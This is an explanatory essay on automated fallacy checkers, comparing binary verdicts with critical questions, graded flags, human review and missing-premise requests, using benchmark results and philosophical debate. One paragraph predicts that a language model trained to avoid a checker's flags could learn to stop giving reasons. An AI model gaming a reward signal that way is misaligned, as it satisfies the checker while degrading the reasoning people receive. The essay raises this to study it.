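# Critical questions, graded flags and human review as alternatives to binary fallacy verdicts

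## What a fallacy checker does and what it can say besides yes or no

A fallacy checker is a program that reads an argument and reports whether its reasoning is fallacious. Researchers have built them for news sites and online comment threads, often using a large language model. *Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that highlights suspect sentences in a news article and attaches an explanation to each. One of the paper's examples is the argument that deaths from extreme weather in the United States have fallen by more than 98% in a hundred years, so global warming saves lives. Even if the figure is correct and would pass a fact-check, the conclusion does not follow from it.

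A fallacy checker's simplest output is a verdict of "fallacious" or "not fallacious", sometimes with the name of a fallacy. Researchers also mostly train and score checkers on verdicts. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) describes the usual benchmark as a collection of short texts, each assigned to a named type of fallacy or to a leftover class labelled "valid" or "none".

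A yes-or-no verdict causes problems when it wrongly labels a good argument fallacious. The reader sees the word "fallacious", perhaps with a Latin name, but cannot tell from the label what triggered it. Instead, a checker could prompt for the premise the arguer left out, display a question relevant to this type of argument, attach a degree of confidence, or give no verdict and pass the case to a person.

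### Fallacies and the good arguments they resemble

*Fallacies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a working definition of a fallacy as "an argument that seems to be better than it really is". Philosophers dispute nearly every refinement of this definition, but it is adequate here.

Some fallacies are formal, meaning that the argument's pattern is faulty whatever its subject. Here is an example: "If it is raining, the street is wet. It is not raining. So the street is not wet." The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else, such as a street-cleaning truck, may have wet the street. Fallacy checkers deal mostly with informal fallacies, where the pattern alone shows little and one has to look at the content. One is the fallacious appeal to authority, or *ad verecundiam*, in which someone accepts a claim on the word of a person who is no authority, or is an authority on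 something else. The usual example is trusting a medicine because a celebrity endorses it.

Appealing to an authority is often reasonable, because nobody can check everything personally. A patient who takes a cardiologist's word about a heart valve is not making a mistake. Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, builds an explanation of fallacies on this fact. People use a mental shortcut, roughly "an expert says it, therefore it is true". The shortcut is quick and usually works, but it leaves out conditions that the full pattern of reasoning includes, such as that the expert should be speaking about their own field. When one of those conditions fails, the person using the shortcut does not notice, because the argument still has the same form as a good one. On Walton's account, many of the best-known informal fallacies are legitimate patterns of reasoning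 used wrongly.

Writing a fallacy checker is difficult because a fallacy and a reasonable argument may share their structure and most of their words, and differ only in a fact about the world.

### The climatologist and the talk-show host

Two invented arguments illustrate the difficulty. They adapt Singh and colleagues' contrast between a climate argument that cites a named climatologist and the same argument citing a talk-show host.

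> A climatologist who studies sea ice says that the region's summer ice will be gone by 2050. So it probably will be.

> A talk-show host says that the region's summer ice will be gone by 2050. So it probably will be.

Both arguments have the same conclusion, which may well be true. A charge of fallacy concerns how well the premises support that conclusion. Here the climatologist's word supports the forecast, but the host's word alone hardly does.

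The climatologist's argument is a *sound argument* as the term is used here, meaning that its premises are acceptable and support the conclusion well, even if they don't prove it. Logicians use the term more narrowly, for an argument with true premises and a form that guarantees the conclusion. The climatologist's argument fails that standard because experts are sometimes wrong, and most everyday arguments would fail it too. The looser sense is close to what some logicians call a cogent argument, one whose premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. Sufficiency comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so careful people will disagree about borderline cases, but the climatologist's argument is not meant to be one of them.

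Both arguments use the same *argumentation scheme*, a common pattern of everyday reasoning that supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. In this scheme, called argument from expert opinion, an expert in a field asserts something within that field, and the conclusion is that the assertion is true. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) stresses that acceptance of such a conclusion is only provisional. News that most other sea-ice researchers expect the ice to last until 2100 would weaken the climatologist's argument without showing that anyone had reasoned badly at the start.

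Each scheme comes with *critical questions*, standard questions about the ways an argument of that pattern can fail. Walton lists six for expert opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two: is the person an expert in the subject, and did they make the claim in their professional capacity? If both answers are yes, the argument creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion. If an answer is unclear, the argument is weak. If either answer is no, the presumption is cancelled, as with the talk-show host, who is not an expert. Calvo Figueras and Agerri take an example from an American election debate, the argument that people are pouring into the country and Americans are therefore losing their jobs. It reasons from cause to effect, so the critical questions are how strong the general link is between migration and unemployment, and whether other factors are at work.

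A *missing premise* is an unstated claim that an argument needs if its stated premises are to support its conclusion. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who says that the forecast predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella. The missing premise is that one should take an umbrella when the forecast predicts rain. In the climatologist's argument, the missing premise is roughly that what an expert asserts within their own field is plausibly true, which Walton spells out for the scheme as a whole. Most people would readily accept this. Because the host is not an expert, the host's argument needs a different premise that few people would accept, such as that talk-show hosts are reliable about sea ice.

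Leaving out a premise is not a sign of bad faith. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, point out that speakers constantly omit what their audience already accepts, since stating it would only slow the conversation down. But doubtful claims can also go unexamined when they are left unstated. The climatologist's argument and the host's both leave out a premise, and they differ in what that premise is.

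If a checker flags the climatologist's argument as fallacious, that is a *false positive*. The argument is *scheme-matched* to the host's, meaning that it uses the same scheme but has a good answer to the question that the host's argument fails. Singh and colleagues built several hundred sound arguments of this kind and found that a trained classifier flagged more than half of them. They conclude that the classifier had learned to recognise an argument's scheme but not to judge whether the arguer used it properly.

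### Five outputs for the same sound argument

Suppose a checker reads the climatologist's argument, detects the appeal to an expert, and treats it as suspect. The table gives invented examples of what the checker could then display.

| Output | What appears beside the climatologist's argument |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Fallacious: appeal to authority." |
| Request for the missing premise | "The argument goes from what one person says to what will happen. What unstated assumption connects the two?" |
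| Critical question | "Is the person cited an expert on sea ice?" |
| Graded flag | "Possible appeal to authority. Estimated chance that this reasoning is fallacious: 35%." |
| Deferral | "No automatic assessment. A human reviewer will look at this argument." |

The verdict is false. The critical question is odd here because its answer is already in the argument, which cites a climatologist who studies sea ice. A reader can settle it in a few seconds by rereading the sentence. The host's argument contains no such answer to the same question. The question can therefore distinguish the two arguments, as long as somebody answers it. Asking for a missing premise works similarly but takes more effort, because the person asked has to formulate an assumption and then decide whether it is acceptable.

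There is also a practical case for questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri argue that language models often lack up-to-date knowledge and sometimes invent facts, and that people do not always agree on what is true. A model that only has to raise a question needs no outside facts. This fits rather well with what Singh and colleagues found. To produce the question in the table, a program has to recognise an argument from expert opinion, which their classifier could do, but it does not have to know whether the expert is genuine.

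With a graded flag, the program makes the judgment and reports how strong it is, as a probability or as one of several levels. The 35% in the table is informative only if the checker is well calibrated, meaning that about 35 of every 100 arguments given that figure are fallacious. With deferral, a reviewer makes the judgment instead. Until the reviewer has looked at it, the climatologist's argument has no mark against its reasoning, although a notice that it is under review may itself make people wary.

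### Readers, authors and models

The usefulness of an output depends a good deal on who gets it. Someone reading a news article usually cannot reach the person who made the argument, so they can only believe a bare verdict or ignore it. A question gives them something to look up, such as what the climatologist has published.

*Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) presents a browser extension that highlights fallacious passages in online discussions and explains what is wrong with them. It also suggests search queries and poses questions for readers to answer and discuss. One of its design goals was to help people reach a conclusion without letting the AI make the judgment for them. The highlighting complicates that goal, because readers see the passage marked as fallacious before they reach the questions. *Skeptik* words its flags "This may be an example of...", and Fan and colleagues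 present this as leaving the final judgment to the user. The wording is more modest than a verdict, but the program still chooses which sentences to highlight, and it may highlight a sound argument, such as the one citing the climatologist.

An author can do more, because they can change the argument. An author who cited the climatologist and was asked for the missing premise could add that the forecast comes from the climatologist's own research on the region. An author who cited the talk-show host might realize they had only the host's word. Or they might remember that the host was reading out a climatologist's forecast, and once they say so, the argument is about as good as the one that cites the climatologist directly.

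*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutoring program that responds as a student defends a passage from a political debate. If a reply lacks evidence, the tutor requests some. If the assumption linking the evidence to the claim is missing or unclear, it challenges the student on that. If the reply is complete but clearly flawed, it offers a refutation. The tutor is meant to help the student see that the passage is flawed, and Shi and colleagues count it as a failing if the student argues the tutor out of its position. This is sensible when the passages are known to be fallacious, but with a sound passage, a student could answer every request well and still not change the tutor's position.

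The recipient may also be an AI model whose argument is being examined. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026), models responded to moral dilemmas and gave their reasons. A judge model identified the argumentation scheme behind the reasons, adapted its critical questions to the dilemma and put them to the model. Judges then scored the answers on whether they were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. This scoring matters because a model may produce a plausible-sounding defence that does not hold together. Unlike the author of a news article, a model is always available to reply, and it can supply a missing reason or withdraw the claim. Henselmans and colleagues left changes of position out of the quality score because revising a view in response to a new consideration can be legitimate.

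### Sparing the argument or softening the error

All four alternatives are milder than the word "fallacious", but we still need to ask whether they avoid faulting sound arguments or only make the same error in softer words.

Running the climatologist's and the host's arguments through the same checker tests whether an alternative to a yes-or-no verdict treats them differently. If the checker says that both "may be" fallacies, only the tone has changed. A grade has to be clearly lower for the climatologist. A critical question can appear beside both arguments, but someone has to find the answer, and the answer has to affect the assessment. A reader who sees "Is the person cited an expert on sea ice?" and doesn't look for the answer may trust the climatologist a little less, which is much the same harm as the verdict does. Deferral to a human depends on the reviewer's judgment and on which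 cases reach the reviewer. If a checker defers only when its confidence is low, the reviewer never sees a confident mistake about the climatologist.

A checker that flags nothing will spare every sound argument, so not flagging the climatologist example counts in a design's favor only if the design still flags the host example.

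## How often checkers flag sound arguments, and what a wrong flag costs

Researchers usually report low false-positive rates for fallacy checkers, but Singh and colleagues found that the tests behind those rates contain very few hard cases. Two annotators read 183 texts that four benchmarks class as "valid" or "none". Only three were scheme-matched arguments like the climatologist's. Most of the others either followed none of the tested fallacies' patterns or were not arguments. In one benchmark, 65% of the sampled texts were fragments, questions, off-topic remarks and the like. A classifier can let all of these through without judging whether a cited expert is really an expert.

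### Sound arguments in the pattern of a fallacy

Singh and colleagues started with fallacious comments from CoCoLoFa, a benchmark of comments on news articles that covers eight types of fallacy. For each comment, a language model wrote two new arguments on the same topic, at about the same length and in the same casual tone. One used the fallacy's own scheme properly. For example, if the original relied on a talk-show host, the new argument might rely on a climatologist. The other used a different scheme, such as generalizing from an adequate sample. A second language model then removed the failed attempts, leaving 655 scheme-matched and 738 different-scheme arguments.

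A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own valid comments and 58.9% of the scheme-matched arguments. When Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on Reddit comments instead, the rates were 5.7% and 62.0%.

The different-scheme arguments test whether the classifier makes these errors because the text is machine-written, since the same model wrote them in the same way. If that were the cause, the classifier should give the original fallacy's name to both sets about equally often. It gave that name to only 0.4% of the different-scheme arguments. It labelled 85.9% of them with the fallacy that corresponds to the scheme they did use, so an argument from an adequate sample was labelled a hasty generalization.

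To check whether the "sound" arguments were sound, three people who had not seen the classifier's output judged 72 of the scheme-matched arguments and accepted 67 by majority vote. The classifier had flagged 30 of the 53 accepted arguments that came from CoCoLoFa. Singh and colleagues also searched the original benchmarks for scheme-matched arguments written by people, and ended up with 13. The classifier flagged seven of those, compared with 19.1% of the other genuine arguments and 5.9% of the texts that were not arguments. Thirteen cases are far too few to estimate the rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 77%), but the result is consistent with the one for machine-written arguments.

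Singh and colleagues then gave the CoCoLoFa items to three language models with no special training for the task: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. Each model had to pick one of the eight fallacies or answer "none". In a separate run, it only had to answer yes or no to whether the argument commits a fallacy. Each gap in the table is the flag rate on scheme-matched arguments minus the flag rate on the benchmark's own valid comments, in percentage points.

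| Checker | Benchmark's valid comments flagged | Scheme-matched arguments flagged | Gap when naming a fallacy | Gap when answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 16.6% | 58.9% | +42.3 | not run |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | +13.5 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | +12.6 | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | +0.5 | −25.6 |

With the yes-or-no prompt, the gap went from positive to negative on both Claude models and from near zero to negative on Qwen. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's own comments, most of which fit none of the eight fallacies. A model tends to let these comments pass when it has to name a fallacy, but it can object to anything when it only has to answer yes. A negative gap therefore means only that the models flagged these comments even more often than the scheme-matched arguments, not that those arguments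 were safe from being flagged.

A language model's false-positive rate thus depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. The confusion between schemes was steadier. When naming fallacies, all three models gave the original fallacy's name to scheme-matched arguments more often than to different-scheme ones, by 25 to 46 points. The difference was smaller for Sonnet 5 than for Haiku 4.5, the less capable of the two Claude models. All three had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, so a model that can reason first may well do better.

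Singh and colleagues warn against treating 58.9% as a checker's rate in practice. Another generator or prompt would have produced different arguments and a different number. The rate in practice also depends on how often people use these patterns of argument.

### The Touché 2026 results

In Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) competition, teams had to separate fallacious arguments from non-fallacious ones. The arguments began as real Reddit comments, and the organisers chose each non-fallacious one because its reasoning resembles a particular fallacy. Teams could work from a "base" text, which is the original comment rewritten to make sense without the rest of the thread.

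In the official Touché (2026) scores for the base texts, the best system recognised 83.1% of the non-fallacious arguments and caught 78.3% of the fallacies. The organisers' baseline, a language model, caught 77.4% of the fallacies but also wrongly flagged 77.1% of the non-fallacious arguments. Because the two rates were almost the same, its flags gave almost no information about whether an argument was fallacious.

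Touché's selected arguments are probably an easier test than the ones Singh and colleagues constructed. Their CoCoLoFa classifier flagged 26.2% of Touché's non-fallacious arguments and 42.9% of the scheme-matched arguments they built from Reddit comments. An argument can resemble a fallacy without directly answering the critical question that the fallacy fails.

Teams could also use "enhanced" texts, on which scores were much higher. The top system recognised 94.9% of the non-fallacious arguments and caught 96.5% of the fallacies. These scores are weak evidence of how well a system checks for fallacies, because the enhanced texts reveal part of the answer. Touché (2026) explains in its participant guidelines that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote each base text to make its scheme clearer and, if the argument was fallacious, to make the faulty reasoning more explicit. In one of the organisers' examples,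 a commenter dismisses Honda because a friend's car died and their own needed two transmissions. In the enhanced version, the commenter adds, "That's all the proof anyone needs", and says that every Honda ever made is the same.

A program can spot that kind of overstatement without following the argument. One entry used little more than word frequencies, yet on the enhanced texts it recognised 88.1% of the non-fallacious arguments and caught 88.7% of the fallacies, better than the best system did on the base texts. Singh and colleagues' classifier, which had not trained on Touché's data, did worse on the enhanced texts, flagging 36.6% of the non-fallacious arguments, compared with 26.2% on the base texts. This fits a program that responds to schemes, because the rewriting had made the schemes easier to see. The base scores are the ones to use, because outside a competition nobody who knows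 the right answer rewrites an argument before a checker reads it.

### How many flags are right

When the best system in Touché's test flagged an argument, it was right 82% of the time. That figure depends on the test's mix of arguments, about half of which were fallacious. The share of arguments that are fallacious, called the *base rate*, may be much lower on a news site or in a comment thread.

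Suppose a checker is given 1,000 arguments, 100 of which are fallacious. The best system flags 78.3% of the fallacious arguments, or about 78. It also flags 16.9% of the 900 sound ones, or about 152. About a third of its 230 flags are therefore correct. The table shows the same calculation for three other entries, using their scores on the base texts.

| Entry | Fallacies flagged, of 100 | Sound arguments flagged, of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
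|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 78 | 152 | 34% |
| Second place | 64 | 114 | 36% |
| Tenth place | 92 | 496 | 16% |
| Organisers' baseline | 77 | 694 | 10% |

A tenth of the baseline's flags are right, the same rate as flagging arguments at random. The second-placed system makes fewer wrong flags than the winner but misses more fallacies. The tenth-placed system catches the most fallacies but also flags more than half of the sound arguments.

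For any base rate *b*, the share of flags that are right is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *r* is the share of fallacies that the checker catches and *f* is the share of sound arguments that it flags. With the best system's scores, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the base rate is above about 18%. At a base rate of 2%, about one flag in twelve is right.

The example treats Touché's "non-fallacious" arguments as sound, although an argument can be weak without committing a recognised fallacy. It also assumes that all 900 sound arguments look as much like fallacies as Touché's do. Many arguments in an ordinary comment thread would not, so the checker would probably make fewer wrong flags there. Most of them would fall on people who cite experts, generalize from evidence or warn about consequences, because the fallacies use the same argument schemes.

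### Who pays for a wrong flag

A reader who believes a wrong flag rejects a good reason. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, describe someone who eats a mushroom, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushroom. This fits the pattern of *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the fallacy of concluding that one event caused another because it came first. But mushrooms can contain toxins that cause nausea, so the suspicion is sensible, and someone who dismisses it because of the label may eat another. The reader may also draw a false general lesson, for example that citing a climatologist is a mistake. How often readers believe wrong flags is an empirical question, and the relevant experiments are covered later.

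When a checker wrongly flags an argument, the author has to defend it, often in public, or change it. Changing it can make it worse. For example, deleting a reference to a climatologist's view removes the evidence along with the flag. Telling people about too many faults can also discourage them from arguing at all. *Putting Critical Thinking into Practice*, a chapter of a textbook that covers many fallacies, cautions students against concluding that there are "logical booby traps everywhere" and that good arguments are impossible.

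If a developer trains a language model by rewarding answers that a checker doesn't flag, the model can pick up the same habits on a larger scale. Singh and colleagues' classifier flagged about half of the naturally occurring scheme-matched arguments but only 5.9% of texts that contained no argument. With such a checker, the easiest way for a model to avoid flags is to stop giving reasons. "The ice will be gone by 2050" is less likely to be flagged than the same claim supported by a climatologist's opinion. This prediction follows directly from the error rates and what such training would reward, but it is not an observed result.

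Wrong flags also make the tool less credible. A reader who checks a few flags and finds two out of three mistaken has good reason to ignore the rest, including the correct ones. Readers may also be less patient with checkers than with other software. Govier, in *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, remarks that people dislike seeing others accused of systematically flawed reasoning and tend to suspect the accuser of being a "smart aleck".

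Missed fallacies also do harm, but the best system in the example wrongly flags about two sound arguments for every fallacy it catches. Anyone who installs it has to believe that catching one fallacy is worth those wrong flags.

### Philosophers against the fallacy charge

Several philosophers have argued that even careful people give unreliable fallacy verdicts. If they are right, faults in the software don't fully explain a checker's errors.

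In "The Fallacy Behind Fallacies" (1981), Gerald Massey argues that there is no theory behind the charge of fallacy, because fallacies are invalid arguments and logic has no general way of proving invalidity. Logicians call an argument valid if its premises guarantee its conclusion. To prove that it is valid, one only has to translate it into the symbols of a correct logical system and derive the conclusion. Proving it invalid would require showing that no translation into any system, including systems nobody has invented yet, would make it valid. Massey's example is "John took a walk by the river, so John took a walk." The inference is obviously good, but for a long time nobody could translate it into standard logic in a way that made it valid. The philosopher Donald Davidson finally did so by treating the walk as an event that the sentence describes.

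Govier replies that invalidity and fallacy are different. An argument that assumes its conclusion is valid, since the conclusion is among its premises, but it is still a fallacy. Many good arguments, including the climatologist's, are invalid in the strict sense. She also points out that people understand arguments well enough to tell when a translation has captured what matters, and once it has, a failure in the logic does count against the argument. In *A good argument that bad arguments are bad*, Botting adds that the step from "this has an invalid form" to "this is invalid" isn't a proof but may still be a good argument.

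These replies seem right, and Massey's point has little force against informal fallacies, which scholars now mostly analyse without formal languages, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But his point is a useful warning for anyone who builds a checker. Because one good reading is enough to clear an argument, the reliability of a fallacy charge depends on how thoroughly the checker has looked for other readings, and a program that stops at the first pattern it recognises hasn't looked for any.

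Finocchiaro (1981), in *Fallacies and the Evaluation of Reasoning*, asked why logic textbooks offer so few real examples of fallacies if fallacies are common errors. He suspected that people often reason badly but seldom in the standard ways, and that many fallacies exist only in the mind of the critic. Govier gives an example of how that could happen. Someone expects an autumn election because governments put out a lot of propaganda in the spring before one, and there has been a lot this spring. If this is an attempt at proof, it commits the formal fallacy of affirming the consequent, which infers the "if" part of a conditional from its "then" part. But the speaker may only mean that a coming election would explain the propaganda, which is a reasonable guess.

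Govier accepts that such charitable readings are sometimes right but rejects Finocchiaro's conclusion. She argues that poor textbooks may only show that philosophers are lazy about collecting examples, and that Finocchiaro left out some books that contain plenty. Jason's *Fallacies are Common* (1989) also argues that ordinary discourse is full of fallacies. In the 1,000-argument example, this disagreement is about the base rate of fallacies. Most flags from even the best system in Touché would be wrong if Finocchiaro is right, but the same system could be fairly useful if Jason is right.

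Boudry and colleagues put the objection as a dilemma, which they call the Fallacy Fork. A strict definition of a fallacy, such as claiming that one event must have caused another simply because it came first, describes plainly bad reasoning that hardly anyone uses. Even a believer in homeopathy doesn't think that one recovery proves a pill works. A definition loose enough to fit what people do say, such as that the earlier event plausibly caused the later one, covers many reasonable arguments. Whether such an argument is reasonable depends on how likely the effect was anyway and whether there is a credible mechanism, and the definition mentions neither. The name of the fallacy suggests a sharp line between good and bad arguments, but the difference is mostly one of degree.

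Boudry has since abandoned the theory altogether, as he describes in *Why Fallacies Don’t Exist (except in textbooks)* (2026). In a passage quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he says he found few fallacies when he tried the common classroom exercise of looking for them in real life. He says students who have to hand something in lower their standards for what counts as a fallacy. A program that has to choose a fallacy from a list is in much the same position. Training data may have this problem too. People were asked to write fallacious comments for the CoCoLoFa dataset, and Singh and colleagues report that experts judged 12 of 237 comments to be "fallacy-like but valid".

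The Fallacy Fork is a strong objection to one-word verdicts but a weaker argument that fallacies don't exist. The talk-show host's word is a poor reason to expect the ice to vanish, and a reader can say why. Boudry and colleagues show that the reason lies in particulars that the name of the fallacy leaves out. They complain that even Walton's careful account of *post hoc* reasoning, as leaping to a conclusion without considering other factors, leaves nearly all the work of judging an argument still to be done. That is true, but a critical question can at least tell the reader what to check, such as whether people usually recover from a cold within three days.

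### Training a better classifier

An alternative to changing the output is to make the verdicts more accurate. Navyansh Singh, the first author of the scheme-recognition study, tried this in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2026) by training a classifier on counterfactual pairs, each made up of a fallacious argument and a version with small edits that make it valid. The words the two versions share cannot help the classifier tell them apart, so training pushes it towards whatever the edits changed. Singh and colleagues describe the bias that the counterfactual arguments exposed as real and persistent.

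A more accurate classifier would wrongly flag fewer sound arguments without requiring more work from readers or authors. The choice of system makes a large difference. At Touché, the winning system wrongly flagged 16.9% of the non-fallacious arguments, while the organisers' baseline flagged 77.1%. The benefit of better training data is less clear, because Singh and colleagues did not test whether a benchmark with more scheme-matched arguments in its valid class would improve detection. Further progress is likely, and it would weaken the case for replacing binary verdicts.

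However, more training cannot supply facts that are missing from the text. In the scheme-recognition study, the language model's instructions called for a relevant expert with the minimum credential needed, so a checker could answer the critical question by reading closely. People often leave this information out. If a commenter writes only "Lind says the ice will be gone by 2050", the argument may be as good as the climatologist's or as bad as the host's. A checker with a search engine might find out who Lind is, but one that has only the sentence must either guess or ask.

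## Asking for the missing premise

If a commenter writes only "Lind says the ice will be gone by 2050, so it probably will be", a checker can ask why Lind's saying so makes it likely. Logicians call an argument that leaves a premise or its conclusion unstated an *enthymeme*.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Separate the premises from the conclusion.
2. Test whether the conclusion follows from the premises as stated.
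3. If it doesn't, draft the weakest plausible premise that would close the gap.
4. Show the draft to the author, who can confirm or replace it.
5. Judge the resulting premise on its merits.

In the climatologist's argument, the premise reports the forecast and the conclusion is that it will probably come true. The conclusion does not follow from the report alone, but it would with a modest additional premise: "When a climatologist who studies sea ice makes a forecast about it, the forecast is probably right." This premise does not cover other experts or the climatologist's views on unrelated subjects. The author would presumably confirm it, and a doubtful reader could look up how earlier forecasts turned out.

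For the host's argument, the drafted premise is the same sentence with "talk-show host" in place of the climatologist. If the author confirms that premise, it fails on its merits. After seeing it written out, the author may prefer to replace it with a different premise, such as that the host was reading out a climatologist's forecast, as in the earlier case.

There is some evidence that people resist a doubtful premise more once they see it in words. Pastor and Oostdijk cite research on Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly let contestable claims pass when the slogans only implied them, but objected at once to pilot versions that stated them openly.

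Both arguments have a gap, so a checker has to do more than find one. In the earlier example of 1,000 arguments, a checker that objected to every gap would question nearly all of the 900 sound ones.

### The trivial conditional

Step three also has a logical problem. Any argument becomes valid if one adds the premise "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". *Enthymematic Arguments* (Hitchcock, 1985) calls this premise the argument's *associated conditional*. Suppose someone argues that two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Mongolia. Adding the conditional makes this a valid argument with true premises, although arithmetic has no bearing on geography. Adding "if a talk-show host says the ice will be gone by 2050, it probably will be" makes the host's argument valid in the same way.

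Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, shows that looking for the weakest plausible premise leads straight to this conditional. Let *P* stand for the stated premises, *C* for the conclusion and *Q* for any premise that closes the gap. If *P* and *Q* together guarantee *C*, then *Q* by itself guarantees "if *P*, then *C*". The conditional is therefore the weakest premise that will do the job. It is also at least as plausible as any rival, because a claim cannot be more likely than something that follows from it. (Burke allows that people may think otherwise until they notice that it follows.)

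A checker that followed step three exactly would therefore ask the host's author to confirm that if the host says so, it is probably so. The author already accepted that by drawing the conclusion, and judging the conditional takes the same work as judging the original inference, so asking adds no information.

### What to ask for instead

Robert Ennis's "Identifying Implicit Assumptions" (1982) distinguishes needed assumptions from used ones. As Burke explains it, a *needed* assumption would make the argument a good one, while a *used* assumption is one the person actually relied on, perhaps without noticing. Ennis treats a used assumption as a hypothesis about the author, which should be whatever best explains why this person argued as they did in this setting. Asking the author tests that hypothesis directly. For needed assumptions, Ennis recommends the most plausible candidate, but Burke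 objects that this is always the trivial conditional.

The checker drafts an assumption the argument needs, and the author's reply is evidence about the assumption they used. If the two differ, it is fairer to judge the author's.

Hitchcock rules out the trivial conditional by requiring a more general assumption. Suppose someone argues that Depo-Provera, a contraceptive drug, is safe because it is an effective contraceptive. A critic can fault this reasoning without knowing whether Depo-Provera is safe, by pointing to the Dalkon Shield, another contraceptive that was effective but not safe. That objection is relevant only if the argument assumes that effective contraceptives in general are safe. If the argument assumed only that Depo-Provera is safe if it is effective, the critic would first have to find out whether Depo-Provera is safe. Hitchcock therefore generalizes the associated conditional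 over whatever appears in both the premise and the conclusion, which here is Depo-Provera.

In each argument of the running pair, the forecast about the ice appears in both the premise and the conclusion. Generalizing over it gives "Whatever a climatologist who studies sea ice says is probably true", and a matching premise for the host. The climatologist's version is too broad because it again covers statements about football. Hitchcock narrows the generalization where context or plausibility calls for it, here to statements about sea ice. A checker needs some knowledge of the world to decide how far to narrow. It also needs to give counterexamples less weight, because Hitchcock's method is for arguments that aim at certainty, and one failed forecast does not refute a premise about what is probably true.

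Burke objects to a similar rule from the philosopher Thomas Schwartz. Suppose a counterexample refutes an argument's general premise but not a narrower version of it, and nobody can see a reason for the restriction. Schwartz would count the argument as refuted. Burke thinks it is fairer to say that the argument depends on the narrower premise, which there is no apparent reason to accept. A checker that reports this makes a milder complaint than "rests on a falsehood" and shows the author that the narrower premise needs support.

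In *Argumentation Schemes and Enthymemes*, Walton and Reed (2005) use deductive logic to supply some missing premises and argumentation schemes to supply others. Analysts can use a scheme to work out what kind of premise to look for, and that premise need not hold without exception. Pastor and Oostdijk turned this idea into instructions for people labelling political tweets. In one tweet, the writer argues that a vaccine was not proven to prevent infection because "Birx says it wasn't proven". The labeller recognises an appeal to someone in a position to know and adds the missing premise that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. Labellers may not add a conditional that merely restates the step from premise to conclusion.

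This lets the checker ask whether Lind is in a position to know about sea ice, which is a much better request than "What have you left out?" The text already supplies this information for the climatologist, so the checker need not ask. The request is then very close to a critical question, which a scheme already provides. Recognising the scheme does not guarantee a correct reading, however. Pastor and Oostdijk warn that a reconstruction can be logically complete and still misrepresent the text.

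### Charity and its limits

The *principle of charity* is the rule that an interpreter should choose the reading of an ambiguous text that makes the best case. It protects sound arguments by keeping a checker from filling a gap with a silly premise when a sensible one would do.

A checker can also be too charitable. If it assumed that the talk-show host had read the research, the fallacy would disappear. The checker should not invent that fact, though the author may supply it.

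Walton and Reed note that charitable interpretation can also backfire on weak arguments by producing a straw man, a distorted version that is easier to attack. This happens when the interpreter thinks that being charitable means making the argument valid. *The Case of the Missing Premise* discusses an argument that moves from a confession to guilt. The mechanical way to complete it is to add "Anyone who confesses to a crime is guilty". This makes the argument valid, but false confessions refute the added premise. The person who made the argument probably meant only that people who confess are usually guilty.

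So the draft premise should give the conclusion good support without trying to prove it. Some arguments may need no such premise. Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, resists reading an unstated premise into arguments from analogy to make them valid.

### How well people and models find missing premises

People find it hard to identify missing premises. Pastor and Oostdijk had five trained annotators label 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration, with at least three annotators per tweet. Their agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement had been as low as 0.018 in early training rounds, and it rose after the annotators had to write out the premises and conclusion separately. They labeled about seven or eight tweets an hour and found more than two hours a day excruciating. Agreeing on the wording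 of a premise is even harder. In an earlier dataset of online debates, annotators' versions shared only 32% of their words.

The main test for language models is *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024). It contains 184 false health claims that each cite a real scientific publication, with 435 gaps in the reasoning from the publications' findings to the claims. One claim is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The study it cites found that chloroquine, a related drug, reduced coronavirus infection in cell cultures. Inferring the claim from this study requires assuming that results in cells carry over to people. A model receives the claim, the accurate finding and the detail that undermines the inference, which here is the use of cell cultures. It must write the faulty premise and name its fallacy.

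Human judges found that GPT-4, with the better of two prompts, wrote a premise that bridged the gap 86.7% of the time. It both bridged the gap and named the right fallacy 50.3% of the time. On automatic scoring, which compared the model's wording with the annotators', the same premises scored only slightly above a baseline that repeated the claim. This may be partly because many different sentences can fill the same gap.

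These summaries came from fact-checkers who were explaining the flaw, which made it easier to see. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with passages from the studies themselves for 114 of the arguments. The result is called MISSCIPLUS. With five attempts per argument, GPT-4 Turbo recovered at best 25% of the gaps, compared with 33% from the summaries. The true figures may be higher, because the automatic matcher that scored the answers was right only about 80% of the time and gave no credit for valid answers that the annotators hadn't listed.

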